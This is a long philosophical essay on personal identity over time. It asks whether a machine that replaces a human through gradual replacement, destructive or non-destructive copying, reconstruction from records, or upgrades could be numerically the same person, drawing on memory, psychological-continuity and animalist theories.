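# Personal identity and successor machines: whether a machine that replaces a human could be the same person

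## What the question asks, and the kinds of successor machine

The problem of personal identity over time is what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another. A woman of sixty points to a girl in an old class photograph and says "that's me". If she is right, presumably something makes her right. Perhaps she remembers being the girl, or one living body has lasted from then until now, or the two share a soul. Some philosophers think there is nothing informative to say about what makes her right. The problem goes back to antiquity, when it often came up in discussions of life after death, as in Plato's *Phaedo*. In recent decades engineers and philosophers have asked it about machines. If a computer or a robot takes over a human's life, with the human's memories, habits and affections, has the human survived as the machine, or died and been replaced by something that only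 resembles them?

### Two meanings of "the same"

Two new copies of a novel are exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity, but they are still two books. If a customer buys one, spills coffee on it and lends it to a friend for a year, it is no longer exactly as it was in the shop, but it is still the same book. Being one and the same thing in this way is called numerical identity. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson gives the example of a replica of the Rosetta stone that matches the original down to its atoms. Someone carved the original by hand in the second century BC and the replica dates from today, so there are two stones even though they are exactly alike.

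The persistence question is what it takes for someone who exists now to be numerically identical to a given past or future being. Olson's *Personal Identity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates this question from several others that people often mistake for it.

When people say that a friend who has come home from a war is a different person, they mean that she is a different *sort* of person. The remark only makes sense if she is numerically the same woman who existed before the change. So a judgment about character does not settle who has persisted. It leaves open the possibility that a machine could share every trait of the woman it replaces without being her, and that she could survive with almost none of her old traits.

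What makes something a person at all is a separate question. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, took a person to be a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. A chimpanzee, a Martian or a computer might fit that description and so be *a* person, but that would not make it any particular human. Using the word "person" in the persistence question can also narrow it. If we ask only what makes a person now and a *person* later one and the same, we leave out whether a woman was once an embryo, or whether she could go on existing in a permanent vegetative state, because a human in either condition lacks the mental life that Locke's definition requires. The looser phrase "a given past or future being" avoids this restriction.

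The persistence question also differs from the question of what counts as evidence that someone is the same person. Courts reasonably identify people by their fingerprints, but having certain fingerprints is not what makes someone a particular person. A woman could survive the loss of her fingers, and a stranger could turn out to have the same prints. The same distinction applies when a machine sincerely reports that it remembers her wedding. The report may be evidence that the machine is her, but the persistence question is whether remembering the wedding would *make* it her.

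Several of the arguments about machines rest on the logic of numerical identity. Identity is reflexive (x = x), symmetric (if x = y, then y = x) and transitive (if x = y and y = z, then x = z). Let x be a woman called Ruth, and let y and z be two machine people whom engineers have created from one scan of her brain. Suppose someone claims that each of them is Ruth, so that x = y and x = z. By symmetry, y = x. From y = x and x = z, it follows by transitivity that y = z, which means that the two machine people are one and the same. But there are two of them, so at least one of the claims is false, though we cannot determine which by logic alone.

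Exact likeness is also reflexive, symmetric and transitive. If two books are each exactly like a third, they are exactly like each other, which is perfectly possible. But if two things were each the same thing as a third, they would have to be the same thing as each other, which is impossible because they are two. So anyone who proposes that some relation, such as memory, is enough to make a later being the same person has to deal with the possibility that a person stands in that relation to two later beings at once.

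### Perry's collection as a map of the subject

The American philosopher John Perry (1975) collected many of the texts that philosophers still argue over in *Personal Identity*, and the order of its six parts outlines the dispute fairly well. Part I is his own introduction, "The Problem of Personal Identity". Part II has three versions of the memory theory, which ties a person's persistence to memory, by Locke and two twentieth-century British philosophers, Anthony Quinton and H. P. Grice. Perry (1972) had already grouped the three as philosophers who analyse personal identity in terms of memory or continuity of consciousness.

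Part III presents the critics, starting with two from the eighteenth century, the English bishop Joseph Butler and the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. One of Reid's two pieces directly attacks Locke. "Personal Identity and Memory", by the American Sydney Shoemaker, follows, and the part ends with Perry's paper on whether the memory theory is circular. Part IV, "Abandonment of Personal Identity", consists of three extracts from David Hume, who held that what we call a self is a bundle of perceptions. The last extract is headed "Second Thoughts".

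Part V is about survival. In "The Self and the Future", Bernard Williams sides with those who tie a person's persistence to the body, while Derek Parfit argues in "Personal Identity" that identity is not what matters in survival. Part VI is a single essay by Thomas Nagel on patients whose surgeons had cut the main connections between the two halves of the brain. Some researchers had wondered whether two persons then share one body. That question concerns how many people there are at one moment, so the subject extends beyond persistence.

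The second edition of *Personal identity* (Perry, 2008) keeps the six parts and adds a seventh. The additions are Shoemaker's essay "Persons and Their Pasts", a new paper by Perry on Williams, and selections from the correspondence between Samuel Clarke and Anthony Collins, who debated consciousness and identity in the generation after Locke.

Perry's own approach to identity over time treats a person as a whole made up of short-lived stages, as a film consists of frames. The girl in the photograph and the woman of sixty are two different stages, so they are not identical. "That's me" means that both stages belong to the same person, and the task is to find the relation that binds stages into one person. Critics object that talk of stages brings heavy philosophical commitments of its own. But it at least keeps the strict logic of identity separate from the looser ties, such as memory, that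 might connect the stages of a life.

The bookseller Antikvarium.hu describes "body transfer" as a recurring theme of the first edition. This is the possibility that a single person has different bodies at different times, and a machine would be a body very different from a human one.

### Five kinds of successor machine

A successor machine is any machine that takes the place of a human, whether or not it is a copy of one. Most writing on the subject uses the term "mind uploading". Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, survey the proposed procedures and call all of them highly speculative. The proposals differ in what the makers take from the human and in what happens to the human afterwards, and both differences bear on who the machine would be.

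In gradual replacement, engineers exchange a brain's parts for artificial ones bit by bit until none of the original is left. David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the most widely discussed method. A tiny robot attaches itself to a single neuron and learns how the neuron behaves and what it connects to. Once the robot can imitate the neuron well enough, it takes the neuron's place, perhaps with a computer doing the processing over a radio link. The procedure is then repeated for other neurons. It might take hours or years, and if each new part does exactly what the old one did, the patient need not notice anything. The result is what Chalmers calls a functional isomorph of the original brain, a system whose parts interact in the same causal pattern, whatever they are made of.

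Destructive copying is meant to produce the same end product by a cruder method. Technicians freeze the brain, cut it into layers, and record where the neurons in each layer lie and how they connect. The slicing destroys the brain. They then load the record into a program that simulates the behaviour of neurons. The technicians could store the record for a century before starting the program, and anyone who thinks the patient survives would have to explain what had become of her in the meantime.

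Non-destructive copying means scanning and modelling a brain while its owner lives on. The tiny robots might observe the neurons without replacing them, or a scanner might observe them from outside the skull. Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon. The non-invasive methods in use today, such as functional MRI, cannot resolve individual neurons (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*).

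In reconstruction from records, the makers build a likeness of someone from writings, recordings, medical data and what other people say about them, without a brain scan. Bamford and Danaher cite proposals to use such material, including the person's answers to questions about their psychology, to set the parameters of a generic humanoid robot. They also cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's older idea of a device that someone would wear for a long period while it learned to imitate them.

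A language model trained on a diary is very different from a copy of the diarist's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues use the terms "simulation" and "emulation" for this difference. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail. The language model is a simulation of the diarist. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

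The fifth kind, the independent successor, is an artificial mind that takes over human roles but isn't modelled on any particular human. Its makers may have trained it on the writings of millions of people, but it is not a copy of any of them. If such a machine ran the company that Ruth used to run, it would be her successor in the way that a new manager would be. Nobody proposes this as a way for Ruth to survive, so the case is a useful test for accounts of personal identity. An account that implies the machine is Ruth must contain a mistake.

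By late 2026 nobody had come close to copying a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Complete wiring maps exist for the fruit fly, and researchers have begun to run them in simulated bodies. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, report that their fly reached 95% of odour sources, compared with 18% for a fly with scrambled wiring. But Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt a published odour-navigation loop of this kind and traced its success to a hand-written rule that used a single number from the network. In the same work, two whole fly nervous systems produced reflexes and rhythms, but not coordinated walking or stable flight. On this evidence,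 running a wiring map does not yet produce a functional isomorph of even a fly.

### Whether it would be someone, and whether it would be Ruth

Chalmers asks whether an uploaded version of himself would be conscious, and whether it would be him. On consciousness, he contrasts biological theorists, who think no non-biological system can be conscious, with functionalists, who think the right causal organisation is enough. He finds the functionalists closer to the truth. Even if they are right, and a machine with the organisation of Ruth's brain would be as much a person as anyone, Ruth would still want to know before her scan whether that machine would be her.

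Olson names the two things she would be taking for granted. Transhumanists want to overcome illness and death by technology, and Olson criticizes their hope that people could move out of their brains and into computers. Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, had said that this would be possible "given certain philosophical assumptions about the nature of consciousness and personal identity". Olson spells out these assumptions. The *AI assumption* is that a computer could have our mental properties, including those that make us persons (or, more cautiously, that it could "implement" someone who has them). The *personal-identity assumption* is that we could become such computer people.

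The personal-identity assumption requires the AI assumption, since nobody could become a computer person if there could be no computer people. But the AI assumption does not imply the personal-identity assumption. Olson says there might be conscious, immaterial gods even if none of us could become one. Or there might be a next world with people much like us, but no way for someone who has rotted in a grave to get there. Similarly, even if a computer could house *a* person, it would take a separate argument to show that it could house Ruth.

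Chalmers makes the same point by imagining a twin, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself with the same organisation and the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead, and knowing beforehand that the twin would live would be at most some consolation to him. So having the same organisation, which he thinks is enough for having the same kind of consciousness, is not enough for being the same person.

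The twin example defeats only the claim that the same organisation is enough to preserve a person's identity. It does not rule out survival by copying. A scanned copy has its memories because the original had them, and a defender of survival by copying can say that the twin lacks this causal link, since nobody derived it from Chalmers. Chalmers is inclined to think that he would survive destructive copying, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before undergoing it. He notes that most theorists agree that survival requires some sort of continuity or connectedness over time, but disagree about which sort.

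## Memory and psychological continuity

Most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century think that the continuity we need to survive is psychological. As Olson describes this view, a later being is Ruth if it has in some sense inherited her memories, beliefs, preferences and capacity for reason. This seems to allow for a machine, since the description doesn't mention a biological body. But the earliest version led to a contradiction, and each revision changed what a machine would need to be Ruth.

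### Locke's prince and cobbler

The original version of the memory theory is in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter that John Locke added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Locke starts with things other than people. A lump of matter is the same lump only as long as it keeps the same atoms. An oak can grow from a sapling and lose branches and still be the same oak, because a single life continues as its matter changes. Animals persist in the same way, including the human animal, which Locke calls a "man". What it takes for something to persist therefore depends on what kind of thing it is, so Locke can ask separately what it takes for a *person* to persist.

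Locke answers that a woman is the person who did some past action if she is conscious of that action as her own, in the way she is conscious of what she is doing now. He remarks that if he were as conscious of having seen Noah's flood as of having seen the Thames overflow last winter, he could not doubt that he had been at both. Philosophers have usually taken this consciousness of the past to be memory, which gives the *memory criterion*, on which a person existing now is a certain past person if and only if she can now remember an experience that the past person had. Olson warns that it is uncertain whether Locke held this view, but it is the one his critics attacked.

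In Locke's best-known example, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body just after the cobbler's own soul has left, and brings the prince's consciousness of his past life. Locke thinks everyone can see that the person in the cobbler's body is now the prince, and that he is accountable only for what the prince did. He is still the same *man* as the cobbler, though, and the neighbours will take him for the cobbler.

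In Locke's view, a soul without any consciousness of the prince's past would not have carried the prince into the cobbler's body. He also allows that one consciousness might continue through a succession of different substances, and says that this would no more make two persons than a change of clothes makes two men. For Locke, a conscious self is the same self "whatever substance made up of". If a machine could have Ruth's consciousness of her past, then by his account it would be Ruth, for the same reason that the man in the cobbler's shop is the prince.

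### The brave officer

Thomas Reid objects with a short story, which *Thomas Reid on personal identity* (Speaks, 2006) quotes in full. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer, and he still remembers the flogging when he captures an enemy standard in his first campaign. Late in life he becomes a general, who remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging.

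Let b be the boy, o the officer and g the general. The memory criterion then leads to a contradiction in four steps:

1. The officer remembers the boy's flogging, so o = b.
2. The general remembers the officer's capture of the standard, so g = o.
3. Identity is transitive, so g = b.
4. The general remembers nothing that happened to the boy, so g ≠ b.

Identity is transitive and remembering isn't, so identity cannot consist in remembering. The case is ordinary, since most people at seventy have forgotten things from childhood that they could still recall at thirty. Steps 1 and 2 use only the claim that remembering someone's experience is *enough* to be that person, while step 4 uses the separate claim that remembering is *necessary*. Someone who wants to save the theory can therefore keep the first claim and weaken the second.

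H. P. Grice (1941) rejected the idea that a self is a "pure ego" and tried to construct selves out of experiences. He started from the total temporary state, which is "composed of all the experiences any one person is having at a given time", as quoted in *The Lockean Memory Theory of Personal Identity*. The words "any one person" assume only that we know which experiences belong together at a single moment, so they don't presuppose an answer to the question of what makes someone the same person over time. Two total temporary states belong to the same person if they are linked by a chain of states, each containing a memory of something in the one before. The general remembers capturing the standard, and the officer who captured it remembered being flogged as a boy, so on this account the general is the same person as the boy after all.

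Grice's relation is built from remembering the way "ancestor" is built from "parent". A great-grandmother is an ancestor without being a parent, and any ancestor of an ancestor is also an ancestor. Chains of memory join up in the same way, so Grice's relation is transitive by construction.

Anthony Quinton's essay "The Soul", also in Perry's collection, offers a similar repair with a broader set of links. Quinton uses "soul" to mean a series of mental states connected by continuity of character and memory, not something immaterial. Two neighbouring phases belong to one soul if their characters are closely similar and the later phase includes some recollections of the earlier. Distant phases belong to one soul if a series of such neighbours connects them. So the general and the boy can share a soul even if their characters are very different, as long as the change happened in small steps.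 Requiring continuity of character makes the test stricter for a machine. A robot that could recall all of Ruth's past but had a stranger's temperament from the moment it was switched on would lack that continuity.

Even a chain of memories leaves gaps, because a person experiences nothing in dreamless sleep and so can't remember it later. Olson points out that if only memories could connect a person to herself, the sleeper in her bed last night would have been someone else, which is absurd. The better solution, which he takes from Sydney Shoemaker, is to count causal links between other mental states as well as memories. Most of the beliefs a woman has at breakfast, for example, are ones she had while asleep, and she has them now *because* she had them then.

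### Butler's charge of circularity

Joseph Butler raised a different objection in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736). He thought it self-evident that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal Identity". Knowledge likewise presupposes truth. I can know that it is raining only if it is raining, so my knowing it can't be what makes it rain. Ayers notes that Leibniz had made much the same point earlier.

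The modern form of the objection turns on the word "remember". Suppose that Ruth and a hypnotist's patient called Clara both seem to remember walking up the aisle at Ruth's wedding. It may feel exactly the same to both of them, but Ruth really remembers it and Clara doesn't. The obvious explanation is that it was Ruth's wedding. If that is the explanation, though, the memory theory depends on two claims:

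- Someone is Ruth if and only if she remembers Ruth's experiences.
- Someone remembers Ruth's experiences if and only if she seems to remember them, they really happened, and she is Ruth.

If being Ruth is defined by remembering her wedding, and remembering it is defined partly by being Ruth, the definition is circular. We would have to know whether a machine was Ruth before we could say whether it remembered her wedding.

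According to the course notes *Circularity objection* (1999), the circularity would certainly be a problem if Locke were trying to show how persons are composed of something more basic, but otherwise he might deny that it is an objection at all. That reply is little help with machines, because we don't already know whether the machine is the same person as the human it replaces. Olson adds that the objection affects only the claim that memory is enough for survival. Even if that claim is uninformative, it is still informative to say that nobody could survive without any memory.

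Shoemaker's solution was to replace memory with a concept that doesn't mention who had the experience. A woman *quasi-remembers* an experience if she seems to remember having it, someone did have it, and her seeming memory depends causally on that experience in the right way. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences, but there could also be quasi-memories of other people's. Derek Parfit imagined that surgeons copy some of the memory traces in Paul's brain into Jane's. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember a storm in Venice in which a fork of lightning struck both a bell tower and the funnel of a tugboat. Paul confirms that he saw this and has kept the newspaper report. Jane can reasonably conclude that she is quasi-remembering what Paul saw.

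Jane has not become Paul. Quasi-memory removes the circularity, but one quasi-memory, or even a handful, does not make someone the person who had the original experience. The theory therefore needs a great many links between the earlier and later person.

Perry (1975) gives another reply in *Personal identity, memory and the problem of circularity*. He keeps ordinary memory but analyses it in terms of its cause, without using the idea of the same person. *The self, part II* sets out a reply of this kind, which deals directly with the hypnotist. The wedding caused Ruth's seeming memory, whereas the hypnotist caused Clara's, so only Ruth remembers the wedding. We can explain this without first asking which of them is the bride.

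This can't be quite enough. If Ruth had described her wedding to the hypnotist and he had planted her description in Clara's mind, the wedding would be one of the causes of Clara's seeming memory too. A causal theorist has to say that this is the wrong sort of causal route, perhaps because it runs through someone's description of the event, while Ruth's memory comes from a trace that the event left in her brain. A brain scan is an intermediate case. It copies the trace itself, and the technicians needn't know that it concerns a wedding, but people don't normally remember things this way.

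A causal theory of memory can specify the right route from experience to memory too narrowly. Ehring (1985), in *Personal identity and the causal theory of memory*, objected that Perry's account is too narrow because it applies to only some persons. We wouldn't want to define the right route as whatever happens in human brains, since a machine could then fail to remember anything simply because it wasn't human.

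Despite these replies, John McDowell has argued that even the newer accounts are open to the kind of objection that Butler raised. Part of the issue is that when someone remembers being in pain, she doesn't seem to learn that *somebody* was in pain and then work out who it was. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) is a reply to him. Parfit's Jane, at least, seems able to leave open whose experience she remembers. If she has an apparent memory of shaving "her" beard and seeing Paul's face in the mirror, she can work out that the experience wasn't hers.

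A more radical option is to give up the causal condition. Vanbeveren's (2025) master's thesis, *Identity-less personal past*, defends a memory theory based on the view that remembering is a way of simulating the past, and so the same kind of mental state as imagining. In the version she favours, a memory need not come from an earlier experience, or even be about an event that the rememberer experienced. This avoids Butler's circle, but it has a serious drawback, because a program that used Ruth's letters to piece together accurate scenes from her life might then count as remembering those scenes. The causal replies seem better. They meet Butler's challenge because we can describe a trace staying in a brain, or a machine copying it, without mentioning whether the person is the same. We still need to say which causes count.

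### Parfit's definitions

Parfit (1973) combined these repairs in a theory built from psychological relations he called "direct". Such relations hold between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the later action, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. Lasting beliefs and desires provide further links of this kind. He refined the theory a decade later in *Reasons and Persons*.

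*Psychological connectedness* consists of particular direct psychological links. It comes in degrees, since there may be thousands of links between two people or only one. *Strong connectedness* requires enough links, and Parfit defined how many are enough. Someone today is strongly connected to someone yesterday if the number of direct links between them is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

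Identity can't consist in strong connectedness alone because, as in Reid's objection, the relation isn't transitive. Ruth at sixty is strongly connected to Ruth the day before, and so on back to her childhood, but she may have very few direct links with the girl of seven. Continuity is transitive, because two chains that share an end make one longer chain. Parfit also defined continuity so that it has no degrees.

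On the resulting psychological criterion, a later person is Ruth if and only if they are psychologically continuous with her, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no one else is continuous with her in the same way. (The last condition is there for cases such as double copying.) Parfit distinguished three readings of "the right kind of cause":

- On the *narrow* reading it must be the normal cause. In the case of a memory, that means a trace which the experience left in the brain and which has stayed there.
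- On the *wide* reading it can be any reliable cause.
- On the *widest* reading it can be any cause.

Parfit's analogy of artificial eyes suggests why someone might go beyond the narrow reading. Doctors give artificial eyes to a woman who has gone blind. Light from the things in front of her again produces accurate visual experiences, though by an abnormal route. It would be odd for her to refuse the eyes because the route is abnormal, since the effect is what she wanted.

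Even the widest reading needs *some* causal link. Conscious Entities, a blog on philosophy of mind, gives the example of apparent memories that happen to match King Charles's. However accurate, they are not quasi-memories of his life, because nothing in his life caused them.

### Continuity without the same brain

The readings lead to different conclusions about Parfit's teletransporter. He enters a booth on Earth, where a scanner records the exact states of all his cells while destroying his brain and body. The information travels by radio to Mars, where a machine makes an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. A man wakes up on Mars with Parfit's memories, intentions and character.

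None of Parfit's matter has travelled to Mars, but all of his psychology is there. On the narrow reading, he has died and a replica has taken his place, because the replica's memories don't come from traces that stayed in one brain. On the wide reading, he is on Mars if the machine is reliable, and on the widest reading, he is there even if it isn't. Parfit (1984) points out that physicalists, who think that all mental events are physical, can accept the two broader readings. They can hold that Ruth's mind is just the workings of a brain without holding that it must always be the same brain.

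Shoemaker's brain-state transfer does not involve building a new body. Technicians copy the entire mental contents of one brain into another existing brain, erasing the original contents of both. Shoemaker imagined a society that does this routinely because radiation ruins people's bodies every few years. They keep healthy duplicates in storage, transfer their brain states, and burn the old bodies. The people who wake up carry on with their jobs and marriages. Shoemaker thinks that the transfer moves a person from one body to another, whereas Peter Unger, who also holds a psychological view, thinks that it does not. They can agree on every detail of the procedure and still disagree about what sort of cause is good enough to preserve a person.

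Conscious Entities argues that memories are probably not separate items that could be moved from one brain to another. Much of what someone remembers is implicit and stored in the particular wiring of her brain. This is a serious problem for the case of Jane, who is supposed to receive a few of Paul's memories while the rest of her brain stays the same. It is less serious for the teletransporter, which reproduces all of the wiring. A brain-state transfer would require rewiring the recipient's whole brain, which would leave little of the old arrangement to clash with the new memories.

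Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, extends these cases to machines with what he calls the equivalency thesis. He argues that if someone can survive a move from one carbon body to another, they can also survive a move from carbon to silicon, assuming the computer can support consciousness, memory and whatever else is important to being a person. Given that assumption, the thesis is plausible for anyone who accepts the wide reading, since a scan can be just as reliable whether technicians use it to build a brain or to set up a program. But the thesis is conditional, so someone who thinks that nobody survives the trip to Mars can accept it without drawing any conclusion about silicon.

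In a survey that Walker admits was very small and informal, most of the students and friends he asked were unwilling to enter the teletransporter. He suspects that they fear the unknown, so he offers a case in which nothing is unknown. In it, we discover that for years aliens have been scanning everyone each night, vaporizing their bodies and putting exact replacements in their beds, because a lingering radiation would otherwise kill us all within three days. Walker expects that most of us would conclude that we had survived years of these replacements, rather than that we had come into existence last night.

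He may be right about what people would say. But they would have to keep using their names and bank accounts whether or not they were the same people, so it isn't clear how much this would tell us. Walker's own conclusion is also weaker than it first appears. He argues that uploading preserves "type identity" but not "token identity", meaning roughly that the upload is another instance of the same personality. He thinks this may be worth having even if the original is lost, but it is not numerical identity.

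### What a destructive copy would need

Suppose Ruth undergoes destructive copying and the procedure succeeds. The machine has her memories and beliefs, intends to finish the book she was writing, and is as impatient as she was. Is the machine Ruth?

On the narrow reading, psychological continuity must have its normal cause, and scanning a woman's brain and running the result on a computer is not the normal cause. Her memories used to persist because traces stayed in her living brain, but now they persist because someone scanned the traces and a computer is running a description of them. A more detailed scan wouldn't change this. Anyone who accepts the narrow reading should regard even a perfect copy as a new person with false beliefs about her past.

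On the wide reading, the answer depends on how reliable the technology is. If the procedure reliably produces a machine with the patient's psychology, the machine is Ruth. If it almost always fails and succeeded in her case by luck, the machine is not Ruth, even though it might be the same down to the last memory. Early patients of an experimental clinic might therefore have worse prospects than later ones, and no examination of the finished machines would reveal the difference. A defender of the wide reading could answer that ordinary knowledge also depends on how it was reached, since a lucky guess is not knowledge even when it is correct. It is also unclear how reliable the procedure must be.

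On the widest reading, the lucky copy is also Ruth, because her brain is still one of the copy's causes and the result is plenty of psychological links between them.

The argument that the machine is Ruth then goes like this:

1. The machine is psychologically continuous with Ruth, and her states caused its states by way of the scan.
2. A scan is the right kind of cause.
3. Nobody else is continuous with Ruth in this way.
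4. Psychological continuity with the right kind of cause, and without a rival, is enough for being the same person.
5. Therefore, the machine is Ruth.

If the machine is a person at all, engineers could in principle establish that it matches Ruth psychologically, that the match came from her brain, and that no other copy exists. But no test of the machine could show that a scan is the right kind of cause for psychological continuity. For people who already hold a psychological theory, whether the machine is Ruth depends on that premise. People who hold a bodily theory will reject the machine's claim to be Ruth anyway, because they deny that psychological continuity is enough for identity.

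The artificial eyes give some support to the claim that a scan is the right kind of cause, since they suggest that we should care about the effect and not how it came about. But the analogy is limited because seeing is something a person does, and two people can do it equally well by different means, whereas two people can't both be Ruth. A replica might have everything that is good about Ruth's mental life and still not be her.

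Parfit concludes that *identity* involves psychological connectedness or continuity "either with the normal cause or with any cause", leaving open which kind of cause is required. He commits himself to the view that any cause will do only when he discusses what *matters*, which he thinks is something other than identity. So one can't simply cite Parfit as having shown that a destructive copy is the original person.

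Another difficulty is that a century might pass between the scan and the start of the program. Reid thought that identity requires uninterrupted existence, because a thing that has ceased to exist can't be the same as one that begins to exist later. The psychological criterion requires only that the links hold between Ruth before the scan and the machine afterwards. Dreamless sleep is a partial precedent, since Ruth isn't conscious then either, but she still has beliefs while she sleeps, unlike a stored record. If Ruth is the machine, it seems that a defender of the criterion must accept either that she existed as a record during the gap or that she went out of existence and came back.

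### A machine that is upgraded repeatedly

Suppose we accept all this, and Ruth is now running on a computer. A human brain inevitably changes, but slowly, whereas engineers could change a machine a great deal in an afternoon. How much could they change before she was no longer Ruth?

Let version 0 be the machine before any upgrades, and suppose that 1,000 direct links normally hold from one day to the next. Strong connectedness then requires at least 500. Each upgrade keeps 80% of the direct links to each earlier version. Between upgrades, the machine forms enough new memories, beliefs and plans to bring its total back to 1,000. After n upgrades, the number of direct links to version 0 is 1,000 × 0.8ⁿ.

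| Version | Direct links to version 0 | Direct links to the previous version | Strongly connected to version 0? | Continuous with version 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 640 | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 512 | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 410 | 800 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 107 | 800 | No | Yes |

After three upgrades, 51% of the original links are left, which is just enough for strong connectedness. After four, only 41% are left, so version 4 is not strongly connected to version 0. But version 4 has 512 links to version 1, and version 1 has 800 links to version 0, so a chain of strong connectedness makes versions 4 and 0 psychologically continuous. The case has the same structure as that of the brave officer, with upgrades in place of forgetting. Provided that the upgrades count as the right kind of cause, version 10 is the same person as version 0, even though nearly nine-tenths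 of the original links have gone. The same would be true of version 30, which would have about one original link left.

The numbers depend on which links the engineers choose to destroy. If every upgrade spared the same 700 links and replaced only the others, strong connectedness to version 0 would never lapse. It is also doubtful that links come in units, since Ruth's belief that Paris is in France may not count for as much as her memory of her daughter's birth. The percentages only illustrate how the definitions work.

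Now suppose that the engineers go straight from version 0 to the design of version 4, and put in whatever memories the intermediate versions would have formed. Only 410 links survive the jump, and there is no intermediate version to complete a chain, so continuity fails on Parfit's definitions. The engineers have therefore replaced Ruth, even though the final machine could be exactly like the one that kept her alive when they worked in stages.

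I don't think this refutes the criterion. History makes a difference to identity in other cases too, which is why an exact replica of the Rosetta stone isn't the Rosetta stone. It is harder to believe that an upgrade that keeps 51% of the links preserves Ruth while one that keeps 49% ends her life. Parfit wouldn't ask us to believe it, because he holds that when connectedness is much reduced, the question "Am I about to die?" may have no answer, even if the person asking it knows all the facts about her physical and psychological links to whoever comes next. If he is right, Ruth could understand the complete specification of her next upgrade and still be unable to find out whether she would survive, because there would be no further fact to discover.

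## The body, the brain and the living organism

In Locke's story, a prince's consciousness enters a cobbler's body. Psychological theories of identity agree with Locke that the resulting person is the prince, even though the human animal is still the cobbler's. A minority of philosophers think Locke was wrong to distinguish the person from the animal, because each of us is the animal. If they are right, Ruth's survival depends on physical facts about a living thing, and having all her memories would bring a machine no closer to being her.

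### Bodies, organisms and brains

The simplest physical account is that a later being is Ruth if it has her body. Williams defends a view of this kind in "The Self and the Future". The account is hard to apply to machines because the word "body" can cover so many things. A woman with a metal hip seems to have a partly metal body, and people readily imagine someone with an entirely robotic one. If a robotic body could still be *Ruth's* body, the bodily account would not rule out her becoming a machine. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, says he has never seen a good account of what makes something a person's body, and he prefers to talk about animals.

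Animalism is the view that each of us is numerically identical with a human organism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014, revised February 2026), the view allows for people who are not animals, such as angels or robots, and for human animals who are not people, such as foetuses. An animalist can therefore agree that a scanned copy of Ruth is conscious and a person in Locke's sense, but must deny that the copy is Ruth.

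Animalists disagree about how long an animal lasts, but neither of the two views below makes this depend on psychology. Olson and Peter van Inwagen think an animal exists as long as life processes such as metabolism and breathing continue, so it stops existing when it dies. Michael Ayers and David Mackie think it exists as long as its parts keep enough of the organisation that made them fit for life. On their view, Ruth could exist for a while as a corpse.

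A few philosophers think that we are brains, or parts of brains, because the brain is the part of the animal that does the thinking. If they are right, each of us weighs about three pounds, and our families have never seen us.

### The thinking animal

Animalism may sound like common sense, but Olson guessed in 2003 that nine out of ten philosophers writing on personal identity rejected it or said things that ruled it out. His argument for it begins with someone sitting in a chair and thinking. If that person is Ruth, the argument is:

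1. There is a human animal sitting in Ruth's chair.
2. The human animal sitting in Ruth's chair is thinking.
3. Ruth is the one and only thinking being sitting in her chair.
4. Therefore, Ruth is that animal.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that Ruth is not an animal has to reject one of the premises. It is only about what Ruth is now, so an animalist who wants a conclusion about machines must add a claim about how animals persist.

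Few philosophers deny that there are animals. Someone could deny it by holding that nothing survives the gain or loss of a single particle, since organisms exchange matter all the time. But many opponents of animalism take Ruth to be something made of the same matter as an organism, and if there are no organisms, no such thing exists either.

If there is an animal in the chair and it isn't thinking, we need to know what prevents it, since it has a healthy human brain and years of education. One suggestion is that the animal is just Ruth's body, and that it is absurd to say that Ruth's body is reading philosophy. Olson replies that it is equally absurd to say that Alice's mind weighs 120 pounds, but nobody concludes that Alice weighs nothing.

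The remaining option is that the animal thinks but Ruth is something else. This leads to the *too-many-thinkers objection*, that there would be two thinking beings wherever we had counted one. The animal would also seem to be a person by Locke's definition, since it can consider itself as itself just as well as Ruth can. In that case some people persist without psychological continuity, which the psychological theorist wanted to deny.

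It is also hard to see how Ruth could know which of the two she was. If she had a reason to think she was not the animal, the animal would have the same reason to think this about itself, and it would be mistaken. Olson's *Personal Identity* compares this with a duplicating machine. A woman steps into a box and briefly loses consciousness while the machine assembles a perfect duplicate of her in an identical box. Two women wake up with the same apparent memories, and neither can tell whether she is the original.

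Some critics have tried to turn this reasoning against animalism. They say that the chair also holds a body that is not an animal and that seems to be thinking too, so we have just as much reason to conclude that Ruth is that body. In *Animalism and the Corpse Problem*, Olson (2004) argues that the critics' case fails for reasons that do not affect his own argument. The problem seems hardest for animalists who think that an animal ceases to exist at death, because they have to say whether the corpse existed before then and, if so, whether it was thinking. Ayers and Mackie think that an animal can continue to exist after it dies, so they can say that the corpse is the animal.

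### Persons made of the same matter as animals

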